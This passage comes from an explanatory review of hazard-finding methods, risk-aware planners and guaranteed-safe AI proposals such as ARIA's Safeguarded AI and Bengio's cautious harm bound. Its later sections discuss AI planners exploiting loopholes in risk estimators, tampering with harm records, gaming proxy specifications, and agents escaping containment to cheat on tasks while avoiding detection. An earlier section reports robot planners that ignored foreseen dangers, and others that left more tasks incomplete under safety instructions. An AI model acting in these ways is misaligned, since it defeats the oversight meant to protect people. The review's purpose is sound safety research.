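Fire chiefs are hard to recruit, so the researchers tested the approach on 56 students, who used a similar system to draw up degree plans. One group could only check whether a plan was valid. A second could also find out which rule a step had broken. A third could ask the software to suggest courses, and a fourth could both look up broken rules and ask for suggestions.

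Only the group with both tools was significantly faster than the group with the bare verdict. Learning which rule they had broken seemed to help students on their next plan. The groups that had this information sped up most between their first and second plans, although the evidence was weak for the group that had it without suggestions (p < 0.1). In their comments, students with the bare verdict asked for more specific error messages. Students who received suggestions deleted many of the suggested courses, apparently because the software didn't account for their preferences.

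Every rule that mattered in the experiment was in both the software's model and a handbook, so the experiment can't show whether a critique makes people more or less likely to notice problems outside the model. RADAR does let people correct the model. In one of the paper's examples, the software requires a commander to alert a station's fire chief before sending either rescuers or large engines. The commander accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects it for engines, and the software replans.

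*Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey for an earlier version, in which all seven respondents thought the alerts increased their situation awareness. Four wanted alerts to block the plan, and three wanted warnings they could override. People need to be able to override an alert if they may know something the model leaves out.

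### Questioning the model

Another approach is to look for gaps in the model before the planner uses it. A *red team* is a group that attacks its own organisation's plans to find their weaknesses. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, apply the idea to a robot's model of its surroundings, which consists of possible states and actions. Each round has three steps:

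1. Software lists what the model allows, in the form of a state, an action and the state that follows. The team rules out impossible combinations and plans responses to unlikely ones.
2. Software lists the assumptions behind each action. The team considers whether the robot will be able to perform it and whether it will have the expected effect.
3. A chatbot asks broader questions, such as whether independent records of failures exist, and the team revises the model again.

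On the seabed survey, the model might assume that a vehicle that starts a leg will finish it. People who ask what could prevent this might well think of fishing nets.

Sheetz and colleagues ran five rounds in each of eight settings, which ranged from a lunar habitat to home repairs. They then took known failures from outside documents, put random combinations of them into 50 tasks per setting, and gave the tasks to a standard planner. It found a plan that avoided the failures and reached the goal in 350 of the 400 tasks (87.5%). It solved all 50 home repair tasks but only 32 of the 50 about a nuclear attack. These tasks tested only planning. Ten of 12 trials with real robots succeeded, and the two errors occurred because the lighting prevented a robot from recognising a hazard by its colour.

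Using outside documents is a strength because it tests the model against failures from a source other than the red team. But the experiment provides little evidence about how well people find hazards. ChatGPT proposed all the new states and actions, and the only person on the team was one of the paper's authors, who kept two to five of its suggestions at each step. In a longer test, the suggestions began to repeat around the sixth round. The model may have been nearly complete by then, or this team may have run out of ideas. Sheetz and colleagues plan to recruit independent experts.

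Identifying a hazard doesn't guarantee a good response either. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) tested AI models that plan a robot's actions. In a fruit-cutting task, some planners correctly predicted the danger to a person every time but carried on without asking for help. In a task involving water, a planner chose to move an object out of the way but left out the step of picking it up. Safety instructions made the models' behaviour safer, but GPT-4o's rate of safely finishing tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.21 because it left more of them incomplete. An experiment with human supervisors should therefore also record whether they notice a hazard, whether their mitigation would work and whether the mission still achieves its purpose.

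### Searching past incidents

People can also learn about hazards from earlier accidents. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that compares a work plan with 65,107 safety documents from US Department of Energy institutions. It retrieves similar incidents, and language models use them to list possible failures, their causes and effects, and ways to prevent them. The system matches the proposed mitigations to safety policies, and experts can correct its report. For the seabed survey, a ten-year-old report of a vehicle caught in a net would probably help more than a more precise percentage.

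The researchers tested the search on five work plans. On average, 92% of the top five documents were relevant. Each plan had about 19 relevant documents the researchers had identified, so the top five included only 24% of them and could not have included many more. Searching by the plan's title alone did nearly as well, with 88% relevant.

Das and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate 20 of the finished reports against the corresponding work plans. It gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness, because the reports missed some hazards specific to a facility. Even that completeness score is hard to trust, because a judge can easily miss a hazard that appears in neither the plan nor the report, and HARNESS uses GPT-4o, a related model that may have similar gaps. Comparing the reports with a list of hazards that experts had compiled independently would be a better test.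 Das and colleagues did not test whether people find more hazards after reading the reports.

*RiskLens* (2026) studied people using a tool that recommends past incidents, though for assessing the risks of AI systems. Participants wrote an assessment plan, worked with the tool and revised the plan. They rated their revised plans as clearer, more feasible and more attentive to their own limitations, and felt more confident in them. The study had no control group, so they might have reported the same improvements after spending the extra time without the tool.

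### Working through a scenario

Some hazards arise in the interaction between the machine and the supervisor. In *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022) looked for these hazards in the design of a small passenger ferry. They adapted a method that the oil and gas industry uses to check control rooms. Twelve people, including engineers, designers and mariners, met online for two hours to discuss one scenario, in which the ferry meets a partly submerged log, stops, holds its position and notifies an operator on shore. For each event, the group considered what could go wrong, what the operator would want to do and how the operator might misunderstand the screen.

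| Weak point | Suggested improvement |
|---|---|
| Nobody had defined when the operator should step in | List the situations that require intervention |
| The notification was in the lower left corner of the screen | Move it to the centre and add a proper alarm system |
| The operator might not know which object the ferry had detected | Draw a box around the object |
| There was no plan for passengers after the ferry dropped anchor | Prepare an emergency strategy |

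A route planner's risk estimate would not normally include any of these problems, because its model covers the vessel and its surroundings but not the person on shore. The NASA drone test shows how much a human operator can matter, since eight of ten pilots missed the battery fault when no assistant alerted them.

Hoem and colleagues report that an earlier hazard analysis of the ferry had not found these weak points. The comparison favours the workshop, because the earlier analysis assumed that a safety operator would be on board, and moving that person to shore was bound to create new problems. No shore operators existed yet, so none could take part in the workshop. The participants themselves judged whether the results were valid.

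The researchers also argue that probabilities can mislead designers of autonomous ships because so little operating data exists, and that describing what the team does and doesn't know may be more useful. They told participants not to spend long disagreeing about how likely or severe each event was. This seems right for a two-hour search for hazards, since the group could spend the time finding another danger instead of arguing over whether one has a 1% or 2% chance.

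### Imagining that the plan has failed

The *premortem* needs no software. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes it as a way to make it safe for people to voice their doubts. The leader announces that the project has failed. Each member then writes down reasons for the failure, the group shares them one at a time, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

The best-known statistic about premortems is misleading. Klein wrote that a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, participants produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

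Later experiments have mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. Their confidence then recovered most after they proposed solutions. Losing confidence is useful if a plan is worse than it looks, but it doesn't show that people have found the right problems.

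Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with 53 students and a plan for handling a university security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. The sample was small, but the result gives some hope that a supervisor working alone could use the method.

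In the most relevant experiment, described in *The premortem*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems nobody had foreseen. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel then scored both the risks and the recommended changes without knowing which method each team had used.

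The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at finding the problems that had actually occurred. This is stronger evidence than a change in confidence, because the panel could check the teams' lists against the real project. There could only have been about 17 to 25 teams, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

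Evidence from real projects is more encouraging about whether premortems help teams find risks than about whether teams act on them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility, and reported that the technique greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams designing video games. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 mitigations. Excessive complexity was one of their main worries, but few scaled back their designs.

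### Testing a planner in the same way

Researchers could adapt the torpedo experiment to test a risk-aware planner. They would choose a past mission in which a vehicle was lost to a hazard outside the planner's model, such as a net. Every participant would get the planner's routes and the same charts, weather reports and harbour notices, including a clue to that hazard. One group would also see each route's total risk, a second would see the risk broken down by hazard, and a third would see no risk figures. A panel would then score the hazards and mitigations each person identified, without knowing that person's group.

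The experiment would need far fewer trials than one that counts rare losses. If half the people shown no risk figures found the net, but only 30% of those shown total risks did, about 93 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A fourth group could do a premortem before seeing the planner's figures. If this group found the most hazards, survey teams could adopt the practice without changing the planner.

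## Proposals to require quantified risk from general-purpose AI

Each planner described so far handles one kind of vehicle and a short list of failures. Some AI safety researchers propose a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write software, give medical advice or run equipment without a separate design for each task. The AI would propose an action or a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a separate component would put an upper bound on the probability of harm, and people would decide whether to go ahead.

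In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) group these proposals under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. They first argue that testing has limits. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results may also no longer apply when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles (with about 63% confidence), but that rate could rise if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to the car. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer the approach used in bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

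### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The p-Sulu Planner, which plans paths within a risk limit, has a simple version of each.

| Component | What it does | Equivalent in p-Sulu |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's actions | Map, equations of motion and random disturbances |
| Safety specification | Defines which outcomes are unacceptable | Entering an obstacle or missing a goal |
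| Verifier | Proves that the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't | The margin formula and Boole's inequality |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The grades for world models run from having no model, through an uninterpretable neural network, to models that human experts have audited or that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to a proof short enough for a person to check. Only the top three of the eleven verifier grades give a strong guarantee, because only they limit what the verifier could have missed after a finite amount of computing.

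The guarantee depends on the world model and the specification being correct. If the model could be wrong with probability ε at each of n steps, a perfect proof that a policy is safe guarantees its safety in the real world with a probability of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of error at each of 1,000 steps, that probability is 37%. Raising it to 99% requires reducing the chance of error to about 1 in 100,000 per step. The guarantee also depends on the hardware, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

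For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road. If the assumptions fail, the car switches to a backup system that satisfies a smaller set of essential safety rules. The surprise index described earlier has a similar purpose.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The best-funded attempt to build such a system in these sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks what another AI would do in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. Frontier models, the most capable available, would help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and search for proofs about it. Simple software would check the proofs. If this check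 did not show that the main policy was safe, a more cautious backup would take over.

The plan's sample specification bounds the probability that someone suffers an injury they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing. Injuries from a power cut at a hospital count if the AI's switching caused the cut, but not if a storm would have caused it anyway. An AI that does nothing can't break this rule, so the designers need separate targets for how well it runs the grid.

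Dalrymple also hoped to persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He estimated that they might agree if the research took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

The programme has since moved away from this plan. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand that was to train the gatekeeper's AI components. Dalrymple explained in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. ARIA then dropped its next funding round for physical systems such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* gives another reason for the change. The original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would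 not make high-risk AI openly available, but events had ruled this out. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can use a similar model without one.

Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models, software and proofs. Its first applications are in computer security, where an earlier US programme showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA has kept the mathematics of the original proposal but postponed work on planning tools with checkable guarantees, the part that most resembles risk-aware autonomy. The programme is due to end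 in late 2027.

### How people would choose a policy

A seabed survey has one supervisor, but an AI that runs a national grid affects millions of people who disagree about acceptable risk. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals offered £3.4 million for research on how such groups could agree on specifications and limits. One suggestion is a *societal risk curve*, which sets stricter limits for larger accidents. For example, a society might accept an accident that kills at least 10 people once in 10,000 years, but one that kills at least 1,000 only once in 10 million years.

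ARIA also asked for *bargaining solutions*, mathematical rules for picking a compromise from the Pareto front. A well-known rule, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the policy with the highest product of everyone's gains over the present situation. Suppose a grid operator and local residents score three policies:

| Policy | Operator's gain | Residents' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 8 | 1 | 8 |
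| Compromise | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Most reliable | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The first two policies have the same total gain, but the compromise ranks first under Nash's rule because the cheapest policy leaves residents with almost nothing. ARIA left open which rule to use.

In an early draft of the scheme, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, proposed that software choose the compromise and give stakeholders a report on it and a forecast of what would happen without it. Stakeholders would then vote on whether to deploy it. He now considers the draft largely outdated, although the 2024 plan still included bargaining solutions and a final decision on whether to go ahead.

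Voters in this scheme would see one finished policy, so they would have even less reason to look for missing hazards than a supervisor with three routes. People would have to find hazards earlier, when they review the world model and the specification. Ammann's plan accounts for this. As AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools seem more likely to help people find hazards than a percentage in a report, and researchers could check this with the test proposed for route planners.

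### A cautious bound on harm

A verifier needs a way to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which model of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces its method with a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory that fits the evidence, and one of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. The true risk can't be higher than the most pessimistic member's prediction, so the committee can bound the risk by always using that prediction. An average could be too low, because the other members can outvote the one who correctly foresees a disaster.

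Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method drops the ones that fit the evidence very badly:

1. Give each theory a *prior*, its probability before any data come in.
2. Use Bayes's rule to update these probabilities as data arrive. The result is called the *posterior*.
3. Rank the theories by posterior. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
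4. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for the proposed action, and block the action if this exceeds the limit.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

> α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

Suppose a team has four theories about a new seabed route, which put the risk of losing a vehicle at 0.5%, 5%, 20% and 50% per trip. Each theory has a prior of 25%. To be 95% sure of the bound, the team needs α below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and chooses 0.01. Other teams' vehicles then use the route without a loss.

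| Safe trips | Posterior of the 0.5% theory | 5% theory | 20% theory | 50% theory | Average risk | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 18.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 57% | 36% | 6.5% | 0.06% | 3.4% | 20% |
| 20 | 71% | 28% | 0.9% | Almost 0 | 1.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.97% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.54% | 0.5% |

A supervisor with a 3% limit who relied on the average could launch after 12 safe trips. Under the cautious bound, they would have to wait until the 5% theory was excluded, after 100 safe trips. The delay would be worthwhile only if the 5% theory were true.

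The true theory has to be on the list. If the real risk is 1.5% and the closest theory on the list is 0.5%, the posterior will eventually settle on 0.5%, and the bound will be a third of the true risk however many trips the team records. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory but requires more caution. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 1 in 20 million, so far-fetched theories could block an action for a long time. The proof also assumes exact posteriors, which a computer can only approximate for any realistic list.

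Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. An agent learned from experience which arms paid more, but the machine exploded if a single payout was too large. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns with each of several "guardrails", which blocked any arm whose estimated risk was above a limit.

With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little profit. With α close to 1, it blocked few arms and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A designer can therefore adjust α to trade profit against safety, but the experiment did not show that the cautious bound works better than a plain average. Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions when the limit was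 10% per turn, since 25 turns at that risk would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

### Scientist AI

A very capable risk estimator could itself be dangerous if it had goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. Developers would train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on the effects of its answers. They could also restrict it to counterfactual questions, about what would happen under conditions that don't hold. Both measures are meant to stop it from choosing answers that influence people or events.

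A Scientist AI could help researchers design more capable systems safely. It could also serve as the guardrail in Bengio's scheme by estimating the risk of another AI's actions. Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported in July 2026 on LawZero's formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would watch, judge and block other models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes the assumptions easier to examine, but it can't replace testing whether the guardrail catches harmful actions.

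### Modelling the world

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it from overstating what is known. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

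The last reply is the most convincing. The second suggests that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and readability for human behaviour. They suggest that the model could list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and that the AI could be required to be safe in every case. This works well when the AI has a safe response to each of them, but a delivery robot that had to allow for any pedestrian running into it might be unable to make deliveries.

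Route planners have the same difficulty on a smaller scale when their models omit hazards such as fishing nets. A general-purpose AI would need a much larger model, covering everything it might affect. No single person could review such a model, and if AI wrote most of it, the AI assistants helping the reviewers might have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it.

### Defining harm

A vehicle planner's specification is fairly easy to write because the vehicle either comes back or doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is much vaguer. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on facts about the user's life that no specification lists, and people disagree about borderline cases. Physics doesn't settle such questions. Even with a perfect physical theory, a verifier would need facts about human cells to determine whether a molecule is poisonous.

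Designers can use a measurable proxy instead, but a strong optimiser may satisfy the proxy without achieving its purpose. For example, if a medical chatbot's specification counts hospital admissions as harm, the chatbot could meet it by persuading sick people to stay at home. A route planner can also exploit a badly chosen measure, such as a risk index that leaves out the collision rules at sea, but it has far fewer ways to do so.

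Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal, and that AI can help by finding cases where two draft specifications disagree. They would start with narrow problems, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Bengio and colleagues would keep the specification in ordinary language and treat its possible meanings as competing theories, so that the cautious bound covers any plausible reading under which an action is harmful. This is an attractive way to handle ambiguity, but they leave open how to turn sentences into quantities a computer can reason about.

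In his early draft, Dalrymple raised the related problem that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He replied that informal judgement is inconsistent too, and that written laws have helped to reduce serious harms. He also pointed to Google, where by his account at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. That is encouraging about the scale of review that is possible, but Google can run its code and fix what breaks, while a society that discovers a gap in its definition of harm may already have suffered the harm.

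### Planners that exploit the estimator

In the optimiser's curse, a planner finds errors in the risk estimates by accident, but a more capable AI could learn how the estimator works and look for its mistakes deliberately. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not found "loopholes in the risk estimator". A commenter on Dalrymple's draft made the same point about proofs, writing that whatever searches for the policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

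The commenter also reported Dalrymple's answer, which was that the verifier should check a policy against a range of models, including pessimistic ones, so that at least one would reveal any trick. The commenter thought that if this works, a very simple example should demonstrate it, and reported that Dalrymple agreed. The gambling machine tests a related idea, but its agent chose arms by their expected profit and did not try to understand or deceive the guardrail. An experiment that rewarded the agent for getting harmful actions past the guardrail would test this danger more directly.

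In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is an advantage when the specification concerns only software. For a plan in the physical world, the checker confirms only that the plan is safe in the model, so a plan that depends on an error in the model would pass.

An AI with access to the organisation's computers might also tamper with the evidence, whereas a seabed planner can't change the team's record of lost vehicles. The estimator would then wrongly infer from the missing records that harm is rare. Bengio and colleagues treat "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" as separate theories. While the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish between them, so with a small enough α the cautious bound will very probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm,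 the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeded, the false records would favour the second theory and the protection could disappear.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, while trying to avoid detection. An agent that will break out of a test to get a better score might well attack a risk estimator that keeps it from its goal. Designers of a gatekeeper therefore have to protect the estimator and its data from the planner, which designers of underwater vehicles have never needed to do.
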